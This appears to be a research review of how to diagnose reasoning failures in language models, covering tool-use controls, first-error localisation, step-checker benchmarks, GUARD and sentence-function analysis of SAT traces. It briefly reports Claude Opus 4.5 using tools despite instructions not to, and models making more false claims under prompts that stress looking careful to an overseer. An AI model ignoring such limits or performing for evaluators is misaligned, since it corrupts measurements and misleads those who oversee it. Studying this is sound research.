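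The low scores without tools could easily come from slips within a single answer. About half of the known terms are active in each example, so depth 127 requires roughly 2,000 separate checks (64 × 32). At 99.9% accuracy per check, the chance of getting them all right is 13%, and at depth 255 it is under 2%. These figures are slightly too low because some slips wouldn't change the answer. Even so, a model that knows the method but makes a few mistakes per thousand operations would be expected to score near zero.

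The high scores with code support this interpretation, because a model can't write a working program for a method it doesn't have. But running code also gives the model feedback. Qwen3-4B-Thinking became more accurate as it got more chances to run and revise its program, and at large depths its first program was often not good enough. Some of the small models' improvement therefore came from finding errors in the method.

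Koplow and colleagues also tested whether the model benefited from running the code or only from having written about the problem that way. When they kept the earlier history in the prompt but allowed no further execution, accuracy was between 0 and 0.4%, no better than guessing. This control used Qwen3 thinking models with 4 and 30 billion parameters, and nobody has reported the same test on the two stronger models. Longer responses don't explain the improvement either. At depth 31, average token use with and without tools differed by at most about 35%, and the 30-billion-parameter models often used fewer tokens with code.

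Researchers should switch tools off instead of asking the model not to use them. In an earlier version of the study, Claude Opus 4.5 often used tools despite being told not to, which inflated its score in the condition without tools.

### Four tests to run before reading the traces

Together, these experiments suggest a way to find out why accuracy falls as problems get harder. A researcher can take problems that the model usually fails, make one change at a time, and measure accuracy after each change.

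| Change | If accuracy recovers | If it stays low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Put a complete method in the prompt | The model hadn't found the method, so these were planning errors | The model already had the method, or can't follow it |
| Ask for single steps, each from a correct position | The steps are manageable, and the failures build up over the run | Some or all of the steps are hard for this model |
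| Replace earlier answers with correct ones of the same length | Earlier mistakes were causing or feeding the later ones | The length of the text or the difficulty of the later steps is responsible |
| Let the model write and run code | The model can state the method but can't reliably carry it out by hand | The model probably lacks a correct method for the problem |

The supplied method has to determine every step, unlike the search procedure in the 2025 Checker Jumping test.

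Multiplying the success rates of all the steps, as measured in the single-step test, gives the accuracy that independent slips would produce, which can then be compared with the original curve. If every step of a ten-disk Hanoi succeeds 99.9% of the time, about 36% of complete runs should succeed, or nine in 25. Only one success in 25 would be very unlikely by chance (about one in 5,000), so something about working through a long run must be making the steps less reliable. Measuring such a small slip rate takes many samples, since 10,000 single steps would contain only about ten errors.

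Researchers should sample steps from the whole solution and look at them separately, because an average can hide a few steps that nearly always fail. They should also try starting a few moves before any step that looks hard. GPT-5.2's hardest checker move shows that a fresh start can itself cause errors that wouldn't occur in a continuous run. (Sampling continuations from the middle of a real trace avoids some of this artificiality, but it answers a more specific question about that trace.)

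Replacing a wrong answer in the history is safer than adding a note that it was wrong, because small models often repeat a call they have just seen fail. The replacement should also correct any running total or position that depends on the mistake. Otherwise the model may correctly update a wrong value at every later step, as it did with the altered count in the ledger.

The code test is the easiest to misread. A model can pass it on a famous puzzle by recalling a program, and passing is weak evidence of how it will do on problems where the hard part is finding an idea that no program will search for. If a model fails even when it can use code, when the prompt gives it a working method, and when it only has to take a single step from a correct position, then it has trouble with the individual steps, and accumulated slips no longer explain the curve.

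## Finding the first wrong step

Accuracy curves and single-step tests can show why a model fails more often as problems grow, but not where a particular attempt went wrong. To find the first error, a researcher divides the trace into steps, identifies the claim in each, and checks it against the problem and the earlier valid steps. The researcher then records the position of the first step that fails this check.

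Some steps, such as "Let me try another approach", can't be wrong because they make no claim. "Suppose x is even" is an assumption, and becomes an error if the model later treats it as a fact without justification.

### One trace cut four ways

Suppose the problem is to solve 3(x − 2) − 2(x − 5) = 12. The answer is x = 8, but a model writes this:

> We have to find x. The plan is to remove the brackets and collect terms.
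>
> The first bracket gives 3x − 6. The second gives −2x − 10. So 3x − 6 − 2x − 10 = 12.
>
> Collecting terms gives x − 16 = 12. Therefore x = 28.

The second bracket should give −2x + 10. The position of this slip depends on how the researcher cuts the trace.

| Unit | First unit with an error | Relative position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Move (each new equation) | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Sentence | 4 of 7 | 57% |
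| Paragraph | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Candidate solution | 1 of 1 | 100% |

Moves work well as steps when the task has a fixed set of them, as a puzzle does. In prose, sentences locate an error most precisely, although many make no claim. Candidate solutions are easy to find automatically, but a wrong candidate doesn't show which step went wrong. The 400-token minimum that Subhnil and colleagues used suits traces that run to tens of thousands of tokens, but it would make this whole trace one step.

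Paragraphs are often treated as steps, but some models leave a blank line after every sentence and others rarely leave one at all. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore removed all the line breaks and had a language model insert new ones at logical boundaries. The model occasionally altered the text too, so they discarded solutions whose final answer had changed.

Another option is to start with large steps and split them further only where something looks wrong. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a checking method called PRO that does this. On grade-school problems, PRO located 68% of the errors, compared with 51% without the finer splitting. However, a version with none of PRO's three additions located 56%, so the finer splitting seems to help only in combination with the other two.

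### Errors the model later corrects

Suppose the model goes on to check its answer:

> Substituting x = 28 gives 3(26) − 2(23) = 32, not 12. The second bracket should expand to −2x + 10, so x + 4 = 12 and x = 8.

The first error is still in the fourth sentence, but now the final answer is right. Published labelling rules give different results for this trace. Under the *ProcessBench* rule, the fourth sentence is the earliest error regardless of the final answer. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* counts only errors that prevent a correct answer, so this trace would have none. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also marks every step that builds on an earlier mistake, so sentences four to seven would all be marked wrong.

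It is safer to record the first error, the step where the model corrects it (if it does), and the first error that the final answer still depends on. A researcher can then compare failed traces with successful ones that contained similar errors. If the record leaves out corrected errors, successful traces will appear to contain fewer errors than they did.

Words like "Wait" don't reliably mark where a model has noticed an error. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sampled 320 responses in which four reasoning models expressed doubt although no error had come to light. GPT-5, acting as judge, rated the model as being on a wrong path in only about 24% of these cases and as reasoning correctly in the rest.

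### Who or what checks the steps

A puzzle simulator can check moves exactly at every puzzle size, provided its code is correct. A solver can also determine whether the goal is still reachable, which catches legal moves that lead to a dead end. Neither can check reasoning written in prose, so a simulator would miss a case like the River Crossing trace in which Claude rejected a correct start. Proof checkers such as Lean can check mathematics with the same certainty, but someone first has to translate the reasoning into Lean, and the translation may add or hide an error.

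People can judge ordinary prose, but they are slow and they disagree. The alternatives are trained step-graders and language-model judges.

A process reward model is trained to score how likely each step is to be valid. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) takes the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error. The choice of cut-off can change the result. If four steps score 0.96, 0.91, 0.62 and 0.41, a cut-off of 0.5 puts the error at step 4, but 0.7 puts it at step 3.

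A language-model judge is a general model instructed to find the error. It can reason at length before it answers, but its verdict may depend on its instructions. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tells the judge that the final answer is wrong and requires exactly one step number, for the step where the problem originated, "not just the symptom". This is sensible when the answer is wrong, but a judge that has to name a step will do so even if it can't find a mistake. On correct traces, the same prompt would produce only false alarms, so a researcher who wants to measure how often they occur has to let the judge answer "no error".

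A judge can also choose the right step for the wrong reason. In a handshake problem from *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), the judge flagged the same step as the human annotators but changed the answer to 22 when it should have been 12. The study therefore gives credit only if the judge also supplies a correction that leads to a valid solution.

Some studies use several judges as their reference. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) used three Claude models to find the first error, and took the median of their answers when no two agreed. If the judges choose steps 3, 8 and 15, the reference becomes step 8, which only one of them chose. Small models looking for errors in their own traces often pointed to a step after the reference. Restarting the model from just before that later step leaves the original error in the prefix.

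### ProcessBench

*ProcessBench* became a standard test of how well checkers locate errors. It has 3,400 solutions, written by 12 open models, to mathematics problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. For each solution, the checker has to identify the earliest wrong step or report that there isn't one. Zheng and colleagues label only the first error because it is debatable whether the steps after it are correct. If a model gets x = 2 instead of x = 3, for example, its later algebra can be valid but still rely on the wrong value.

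At least three experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics examined each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers brought in one or two more until three experts agreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three experts agreed. Even these experts hesitated over the olympiad problems when they weren't sure of the right approach, so the researchers gave them reference solutions.

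The benchmark's score combines two accuracies:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

Here a is the share of faulty solutions in which the checker correctly identifies the first wrong step, and b is the share of correct solutions it approves. A checker that approves everything has b = 1 and a = 0, so it scores zero. The table gives scores out of 100 for some of the checkers tested in 2024.

| Checker | GSM8K (grade school) | MATH (competition) | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH (olympiad) |
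| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-mini, as judge | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, as judge | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 |
| GPT-4o, as judge | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| Step-grader trained on human labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B, step-grader | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Math-Shepherd, step-grader | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |

Every checker in the table did worse on olympiad problems than on grade-school ones, but the two reasoning models did best at every level. Part of Skywork's steep drop may come from its cut-off, which the researchers set to get the best score on GSM8K.

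Math-Shepherd learned from automatic labels, which rate a step by how often continuations from it reach the right answer. Zheng and colleagues argue that these labels become less trustworthy as problems get harder, because a larger share of the models' right answers then come from solutions with wrong steps. The experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of solutions with a correct final answer on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. These figures are a reason to check successful traces as carefully as failed ones.

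### Harder tests for checkers

*Hard2Verify* applied the test to 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Human annotators spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to grade steps, scored 78.3 on *ProcessBench* but 37.3 at finding the first error in these solutions. Llama-3.3-70B's score fell from 58.0 to 2.5. GPT-5 scored highest, at 69.7.

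The weaker checkers failed because they approved nearly every step. In one solution, Gemini claimed a general identity after showing that it held for a single input, and the open model Seed-OSS-36B accepted this without comment. But the two benchmarks differ in more than difficulty. The solutions in the harder one came from stronger models, and its annotators also marked steps wrong for insufficient support.

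How a checker is used also affects its score. Pandit and colleagues had the checker judge every step, then took the first one it rejected. This raised GPT-5's score from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8, but lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2 to 33.6. When the task was to label every step, longer reasoning raised the score of the open model gpt-oss-120B from 61.5 to 74.6. A majority vote among up to 16 quick judgements by the smaller gpt-oss-20B hardly helped, as one would expect if the judgements tended to miss the same errors.

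Finding the first error was still harder than labelling steps in 2026. On the tool-using agents in *AgentProcessBench* (2026), the best checker, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but identified the first error in only 65.8% of cases. When an early mistake makes every later step wrong, a checker can easily recognize that the later steps are wrong and still miss the first error.

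Wang and colleagues designed PRO for this problem. In the algebra trace, a checker reading forward might accept −2x − 10 and flag an error only when x = 28 fails the final check. PRO also checks whether each step properly supports the next one. It then picks up to five suspect steps, rewrites each, and checks whether the inconsistency disappears. But on medical traces with planted errors, it located only 27% to 42% of the errors, depending on the checking model. It also rejected more correct traces than a simpler forward-reading method.

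### Least reliable where failures are most common

The human labels in *ProcessBench* also became less certain as the problems got harder. The first three experts agreed on 66.7% of the solutions judged faulty in GSM8K, but only 47.8% in Omni-MATH. Worse labels could therefore account for part of the drop in the checkers' scores.

Wang and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by deliberately introducing errors into traces for generated arithmetic problems, so they knew where the errors were. They used Llama-3.3-70B to check the traces.

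| Problem size | Forward-reading method | PRO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 99.4 | 98.4 |
| 4 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
| 6 | 72.3 | 79.8 |
| 8 | 46.6 | 56.5 |

The checker gets worse as problems become more complex, which distorts any comparison between complexity levels. Suppose 20 of 100 traces at an easy level contain an error, and the checker locates the first error in 90% of those 20. It gets two wrong. If 80 of 100 traces at a hard level contain an error and the checker locates the first error in half of them, it gets 40 wrong. A map of first errors is then least reliable at the hard levels, which supply most of its data.

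A checker that misses the true first error will record a later one, or none, while one that sometimes rejects valid steps will record errors too early, especially in long traces. If a checker wrongly rejects 1% of valid steps, it has a 63% chance of rejecting at least one in 100.

Researchers can measure both problems by planting errors in correct traces at each level. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) tested human readers this way, inserting wrong calculations and false premises into traces for nine problems. A checker's accuracy is the share of planted errors it locates, and its false-alarm rate is the share of unaltered traces in which it reports an error. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, though, so the checker will probably do worse on real failures. Pandit and colleagues used only natural errors for this reason.

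### Comparing positions when traces differ in length

Harder problems usually have longer traces, so step 30 can be near the end of one trace and near the beginning of another. Dividing the step number by the trace length gives each step a relative position, but this creates a different problem. The table shows the results for a hypothetical model that has a 2% chance of making its first error at every step and never recovers, so its reliability is the same at every difficulty level.

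| | 20-step traces | 200-step traces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traces with an error | 33% | 98% |
| Median first error in failed traces | step 9 | step 34 |
| Relative position of that step | 45% | 17% |
| First errors in the first 30% of the trace | 34% | 72% |
| Hazard per step | 2% | 2% |

The model is equally reliable on the easier and harder problems, but only the hazard, which leaves out traces that have already gone wrong, shows this. The model seems to last longer on the harder problems if we measure the absolute position of the first wrong step, and to fail earlier if we measure its relative position. The hazard calculation has to include successful traces, since they also got through each step without an error. Repeating the calculation per 100 tokens is worthwhile because steps differ in size.

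Absolute position is still useful for spotting effects of the set-up. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), which records AI agents doing scientific tasks, 68.1% of first errors occurred at step 0, the first use of a tool. This is partly because the first real action in a run is usually a tool call. A checker that always picked step 0 would score 68.1%, so an accuracy of 70% on this set would be unimpressive.

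### Early errors in a small model

*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* makes the best-known case that reasoning goes wrong early. The researchers collected traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on problems from two American math competitions, AMC and AIME. They split each trace at blank lines. Gemini 3 Pro labeled each segment valid or invalid, and people checked the quality of its labels. The researchers defined a failure onset as an invalid segment directly after a valid one.

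Over 85% of the onsets fell in the first 30% of the trace, and 43.5% of the failed traces had exactly one invalid segment. Average entropy jumped at the onset and was generally higher in invalid segments than in valid ones. When the researchers sampled new continuations from the last valid segment, at least one reached the correct answer in more than 20% of failed traces. They conclude that a few early decisions cause most failures, and that the model then builds a long stretch of plausible reasoning on the mistake.

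The same long stretch makes the errors look earlier than they were. An error at segment 20 is halfway through a 40-segment trace, but if the model writes 60 more segments because of the error, it falls in the first fifth. In the study's tests, this model solved about one in six AIME problems. If its chance of a first error had been constant and all traces equally long, about 50% of first errors would fall in the first 30% of the trace. If failed traces were twice as long because of what the model wrote after the error, the figure would be about 79%. Lengthening alone could therefore account for much of the concentration, and measuring the hazard per segment would show how much remains unexplained.

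The pattern is less extreme in other studies. On the olympiad problems in *ProcessBench*, many errors came between the second and sixth steps, and the faulty solutions averaged almost nine steps. In *Hard2Verify*, models tended to start correctly and go wrong in the middle. Both studies used written solutions rather than long reasoning traces, so their results don't contradict the 85% figure, but they suggest that early failure isn't a general rule.

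The judge marked a segment invalid if it introduced a fatal error, so later segments that correctly built on the error could pass. The 43.5% figure therefore doesn't mean that the rest of the trace was sound. In the algebra trace, only the second paragraph introduces an error, but everything after it is useless.

To decide whether an error prevents the correct final answer, the judge must be given that answer or work it out. A judge that has the end of the trace may also mark an early step as wrong when it would otherwise have accepted it. Showing the judge only the text up to each segment, without the answer, would test for this. If the onsets stayed in the same places, the evidence for the finding would be much stronger.

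The 20% figure for recoverable failures depends on how many continuations the researchers sampled. If a prefix has a 5% chance of leading to a success, at least one of four continuations will succeed 19% of the time, and at least one of 32 will succeed 81% of the time. In the remaining traces, no continuation from the last valid segment succeeded. Some of these failures may be what Subhnil and colleagues call capability gaps, in which case avoiding the labelled step would not have saved the attempt.

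The entropy result may not extend to other models. Kim and colleagues found that when two Qwen models without reasoning training attempted AIME problems, entropy fell at similar rates in correct and incorrect solutions. Both findings may be right, because a brief jump at the point of error could disappear in an average over many traces. But researchers can't align the traces to see the jump unless they already know where the errors are.

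### The GUARD method

The same researchers used their findings to build GUARD, a method that steers the model while it writes. At each paragraph break, GUARD compares the entropy of the next token with the entropies so far. If it is above their 90th percentile, GUARD generates three continuations of 200 tokens each. One continues normally, one begins with "Wait," and one begins with "Let me reconsider:". GUARD keeps the continuation with the lowest average entropy. When less than a fifth of the token budget remains, it also ends the reasoning as soon as the model is about to write "Wait".

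| Model | Average accuracy without GUARD | With GUARD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 36.2% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.3% | 59.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 61.8% | 71.3% |

These averages cover eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. GUARD used 10% to 14% more tokens. On average it did better than Reflexion, a method that has the model revise its answer, although in these tests Reflexion had the advantage of a signal showing when an answer was wrong.

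The gains are good evidence that GUARD works, but weaker evidence that it works by catching early errors. Without the rule for ending the reasoning, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell to 53.0%, only 1.7 points above the result without GUARD. That rule acts at the end of a trace, and it probably matters so much because a model that is still reasoning at the 10,000-token limit may never give an answer. The three continuations do contribute, as removing any one of them lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 5.5 points. But low entropy only shows that the model is confident in a continuation, which could still be wrong, and nobody has shown that GUARD intervenes at the points where errors occur.

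### Errors in working through a program

Running a program gives a reliable record to check a model's reasoning against. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four reasoning models from 2025 could predict the results of 427 Python programs, with 12 inputs for each. The models were right 85% to 98% of the time. For each wrong prediction, three researchers independently marked the first program statement where the reasoning departed from what the program does, and three others reviewed the labels. The team sorted the failures into nine types.

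| Error type | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Computation | Working out 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 |
| Indexing | Counting from −11 up to −1 in a loop that never runs |
| Control flow | Treating two different characters as equal |
| Skipped statement | Leaving out an update inside a loop |
| Misreported output | Deriving "aaayyyaba" but answering "aaayyyaab" |
| Misread input | Getting the length of a string wrong |
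| Built-in function | Applying Python's `split` function incorrectly |
| Hallucination | Claiming that a program would exceed a time limit when it would finish |
| Missing verification | Not checking whether 2,639 is prime (it is 7 × 13 × 29) |

Computation errors made up nearly half of the failures on valid inputs, about 670 of 1,424. In most failures, the reasoning first went wrong at simple statements such as assignments and arithmetic, not at loops or conditions. Abdollahi and colleagues then corrected 58% of the computation errors by giving the models help from a tool.

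Nearly all of these are execution errors because the program supplies the method. The proportions would differ if the model had to find the method itself. The study also examined only wrong predictions, so it can't show which types of error the models usually notice and repair. Misreported outputs deserve attention because the trace may contain no wrong step before the answer.

### Failures without a wrong step

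Kim and colleagues argue that models without reasoning training fail mainly through "silent divergence", in which the reasoning drifts away from the correct answer while each step still looks coherent. No contradiction appears, so nothing prompts the model to correct itself. They had GPT-5 examine 9,644 wrong answers that five Qwen models gave to mathematics problems, and it flagged 58% as silent divergence. The share for each model was between 54% and 62%.

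These percentages don't measure silent divergence as the paper defines it. GPT-5's instructions were to look for repetition, a switch to a different problem, incoherent statements, endless loops, and invented facts that later steps build on. Most of these are obvious to a reader. The sign error in the algebra trace is silent, but it fits none of the five descriptions. GPT-5 also had the information that every answer it saw was wrong, and without correct answers for comparison, we can't tell how often it would have flagged a successful trace.

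The flagged traces show a limit of looking for the first error. In one of them, Qwen3-8B-Base tries to minimise a² + b² + c² and writes the identity a² + b² + c² = (a + b + c)² − 2(ab + bc + ca). It then writes that a + b + c is unknown and that another approach is needed, but repeats the same identity. It is still doing this at step 245. The identity is true, so a checker that judges each step by itself could approve hundreds of steps in a row.

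## Reading the shape of a whole trace

Even when no step in a trace is wrong, researchers can sometimes detect a failure from how the whole trace is organised, such as how often the model returns to the same activity or how early it starts to conclude. The main difficulty is that these features also vary with the trace's length and the model's writing style.

### Tagging each sentence by its function

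The usual method labels each sentence in a trace by what it does, whether or not it is correct. For satisfiability problems, Sourav and Balwani label sentences as planning, assigning values to variables, checking clauses, backtracking (rejecting an earlier choice), concluding, or "other".

Suppose a formula has three variables and four clauses:

- A or B
- not A, or C
- not B, or not C
- not A, or not C

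The only solution makes A false, B true and C false. The table shows two invented attempts of ten sentences each.

| | Successful attempt | Function | Failed attempt | Function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A is in most clauses, so start there. | planning | Try values for all three at once. | planning |
| 2 | Let A be true. | assigning | Let A and C be true and B false. | assigning |
| 3 | Let C be true, for the second clause. | assigning | A is true, so the first clause holds. | checking |
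| 4 | Now the fourth clause fails. | checking | C is true, so the second holds. | checking |
| 5 | So A can't be true. | backtracking | B is false, so the third holds. | checking |
| 6 | Let A be false and B true. | assigning | Checking again, the first holds. | checking |
| 7 | The first clause holds. | checking | The second holds. | checking |
| 8 | Let C be false, for the third clause. | assigning | The third holds. | checking |
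| 9 | All four clauses hold. | checking | So this assignment works. | concluding |
| 10 | The formula is satisfiable. | concluding | The formula is satisfiable. | concluding |

In the failed attempt, every check the model makes is correct, but it never checks the fourth clause, which its assignment doesn't satisfy. The model correctly concludes that the formula is satisfiable, but Sourav and Balwani would still mark the answer wrong because they require an assignment that satisfies the formula.

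A transition matrix records which function tends to follow which. To build one, a researcher counts each pair of neighbouring functions and divides by the total number of pairs that start with the same function. In the successful attempt, three of the four assigning sentences come just before a checking sentence and one comes just before another assigning sentence, so the assigning row has 0.75 for checking and 0.25 for assigning.

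| From | To assigning | To checking | To backtracking | To concluding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Assigning | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Checking | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Backtracking | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Transition entropy measures how varied these choices are. It is the average of the rows' entropies, weighted by the number of transitions in each row. The assigning row has an entropy of 0.81 bits and the checking row 1.58 bits, while the other two have zero entropy. The weighted average over the nine transitions is (4 × 0.81 + 3 × 1.58) / 9, or 0.89 bits.

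Cycle rate measures how often a trace returns to a recent pattern. Sourav and Balwani describe both measures in words, so each can be calculated in more than one way. Here the cycle rate is the share of neighbouring pairs that have already occurred in the trace.

| Measure | Successful attempt | Failed attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of sentences that check | 30% | 60% |
| Cycle rate | 2 of 9 (22%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |
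| Transition entropy | 0.89 bits | 0.43 bits |
| Concluding begins after | 90% of the trace | 80% of the trace |

All of these measures depend on the labels. Sourav and Balwani assign labels with a program that looks for fixed text patterns, which is repeatable but can mislabel unusual wording. *Thought Anchors* (2025) instead has a language model tag each sentence and list the earlier sentences that sentence draws on. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) uses no predefined labels. It groups similar steps automatically and calculates transitions between the groups. Human labels provide a check on such methods. In the hand-labelled traces of *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025), carrying out a step often follows planning, as expected.

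### Failures on satisfiable formulas

Sourav and Balwani tested five open models at difficulty levels 2 to 6, giving them each formula with three prompts. One prompt was plain. In another, they told the models that an overseer would check whether the reasoning looked careful, and in the third they stressed appearing attentive and methodical. In 91 of the 127 combinations of formula and prompt they compared across models, at least one model was right and another was wrong. Of these 91, 25 were at level 2, 27 at level 3, 29 at level 4 and ten at level 5.

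The main comparison uses 105 pairs of traces in which Llama3-8B answered incorrectly and Qwen3-14B answered correctly, given the same formula and prompt. The wrong traces were about 3,300 characters long, compared with 7,900 for the correct ones. Checking made up 61% of the sentences in the wrong traces and 49% in the correct ones. The wrong traces also had a higher cycle rate and lower transition entropy, and they began concluding earlier, 77.1% of the way through rather than 89.8%.

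The wrong traces mentioned about as many clauses as the correct ones, so ignoring part of the formula, as in the invented attempt, doesn't explain the difference. Sourav and Balwani call the pattern premature verification collapse. In their account, the model settles into repeated checking before it has explored enough to support an answer.

Part of the difference in timing follows from length. A conclusion that starts 77.1% of the way through an average wrong trace of 40 sentences takes up about nine sentences. In a 60-sentence trace, the average for the correct ones, a nine-sentence conclusion would start at 85%. More than half of the gap could therefore come from trace length alone. (The correct Qwen3-14B traces average exactly 60.00 sentences in two separate comparisons, which suggests that the analysis stopped at 60. If so, it left out the end of the longest traces.)

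Style is an even bigger problem, because Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B write differently whether or not they succeed. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) found that reasoning models looped between exploring, monitoring and verifying much more often than ordinary instruction-following models, which mostly moved straight ahead. You can therefore tell two kinds of model apart by their transition matrices even if the matrices contain no information about which answers are right.

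### Comparing a model with itself

Sourav and Balwani also made two comparisons that reduce this problem. The first compares wrong traces from Llama3-8B with correct traces from Llama3-70B, a larger model from the same family. The second compares wrong and correct traces that a single model wrote for the same formula and prompt. The table shows the average for wrong traces minus the average for correct ones.

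| Measure | Llama3-8B wrong, Qwen3-14B right | Llama3-8B wrong, Llama3-70B right | Llama3-8B with itself | Llama3-70B with itself | OLMo2-13B with itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Characters | −4,643 | +1,270 | +241 | +62 | −212 |
| Checking, in points | +12 | −3 | −3 | −2 | −7 |
| Backtracking, in points | +2 | +3 | +2 | +1 | +2 |
| Cycle rate | +0.11 | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.09 |
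| Transition entropy | −0.27 | −0.03 | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.10 |

Most of the collapse pattern disappears. Sourav and Balwani call repetition and reduced variety the robust signs because both remain in the comparison between the two Llama models. But those differences are very small, and in all three within-model comparisons, the wrong traces were slightly less repetitive than the correct ones. They don't report when the traces began concluding in these tighter comparisons, so the 77.1% and 89.8% figures may also reflect the difference between the two models.

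More frequent backtracking is the only sign of a wrong trace that holds in every column of the table. The effect is small in absolute terms. Llama3-8B backtracked about 1.6 times in a wrong trace and 0.8 times in a correct one. Backtracking may also be a symptom of failure rather than a cause, since a model that has run into trouble has more reason to revise its choices.

### Warnings before the answer

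The researchers then tested whether these measures could flag a failure while the model was still writing. They recalculated the measures at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each trace and combined them into a score. They set each model's alarm threshold using its correct traces on half of the problems and tested it on the other half.

| Model | Wrong traces flagged before the answer | Median warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
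| Llama3-8B | 80.2% | 23 sentences |
| OLMo2-13B | 78.2% | 17.5 sentences |
| Llama3-70B | 35.7% | none |

We can't judge how useful the alarm is from these figures without its false-alarm rate, which Sourav and Balwani don't report. An alarm that went off on every trace would flag 100% of the failures. The timing of the warnings gives some reason to suspect many false alarms. Based on the average lengths given earlier, Llama3-8B starts its conclusion around sentence 31, so a warning 23 sentences earlier would come around sentence 8, in the first quarter of the trace. But the score distinguished wrong traces from correct ones better than chance only near the end. Sourav and Balwani recommend testing the score against simple alternatives such as trace length.

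### The wrong procedure on unsatisfiable formulas

A model can show that a formula is satisfiable by finding one assignment that works, but to show that it is unsatisfiable, the model has to rule out every assignment. For example, every assignment satisfies three of the four clauses "A or B", "A or not B", "not A or B" and "not A or not B", so each one seems nearly to work. A proof splits the problem into cases. If A is true, the third clause requires B to be true, which breaks the fourth. If A is false, the first clause requires B to be true, which breaks the second.

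The Qwen models solved nearly all the unsatisfiable formulas, but the Llama and OLMo models often called them satisfiable. In the mixed-success band, Llama3-70B was right on 52.6% of satisfiable formulas and 15.9% of unsatisfiable ones. It wrongly claimed a solution in 80% of its completed answers to the unsatisfiable formulas. This error occurred with all three prompts, and more often with the two that stressed appearances. The wrong traces contained more checking of candidate assignments and less searching for contradictions than the correct ones.

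A trace that ends by claiming a solution will be worded differently from one that doesn't, so the researchers tried to remove the effect of the answer. When they left out answer-related measures, the remaining ones still separated wrong traces from right ones well, with an AUROC of about 0.80 for both Llama models and 0.91 for OLMo2-13B. They take this as evidence that the reasoning itself was organised differently. In another test, they deleted the sentences that stated or committed to an answer, and AUROC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, hardly better than guessing. Much of the separation therefore seems to come from the end of the trace, and these measures couldn't have warned of the failure in advance.

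Their strongest result came from rerunning Llama3-70B on the problems where it had wrongly claimed a solution. The new prompt described the missing procedure: pick a variable, split into cases, follow the forced consequences and look for contradictions. Accuracy rose from 13.3% to 85.0%, and 44 of the 52 wrong claims became correct. With a control prompt containing only a warning that the previous answer might be wrong and a request for another careful attempt, the model corrected six of the 52, and accuracy was 10.0%.

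The control rules out that a second attempt alone was enough. It doesn't establish that the procedure made the difference, because the researchers also told the model in the repair prompt that the formula might be unsatisfiable and that it should try to prove this. Every formula in the test was unsatisfiable, and they graded only the answer, not the proof, so a model could have scored 100% by taking the hint and answering "unsatisfiable" every time. Running the same prompt on satisfiable formulas would show how often it leads the model to reject a formula that has a solution. The new traces did contain more searching for contradictions, at 11.0% of sentences compared with 6.6%, but the researchers had asked for that in the prompt.

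If the result holds up, these failures are planning errors. The model could split a problem into cases when told to, but on its own it chose a method suited to the opposite kind of problem. This can happen even when every check in the trace is correct.

### Uncertainty over growing prefixes

Thoria and colleagues also study whole traces, but use token probabilities instead of sentence labels. At every token they calculate five measures of uncertainty:

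- the entropy of the model's probabilities
- the gap between the two most probable tokens
- the negative logarithm of the highest probability
- the number of tokens needed to reach a total probability of 90%
- the share of candidate tokens that are nearly as probable as the top one

They take the average and the extreme value of each over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, and over the whole trace. A simple classifier then uses these ten numbers to predict whether the final answer will be wrong. They score the classifier by PR-AUC, which combines the share of its alarms that are right with the share of failures it catches. A perfect classifier scores 1, and guessing scores the failure rate.

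If a prefix predicts failure better than the whole trace does, the paper calls the pattern committed failure and the length of the most predictive prefix the commitment point. It interprets this pattern to mean that the model has settled on a wrong path by then, so the later text adds only noise. If the whole trace predicts failure best, the paper calls the pattern persistent uncertainty, meaning that the model never settles on a path.

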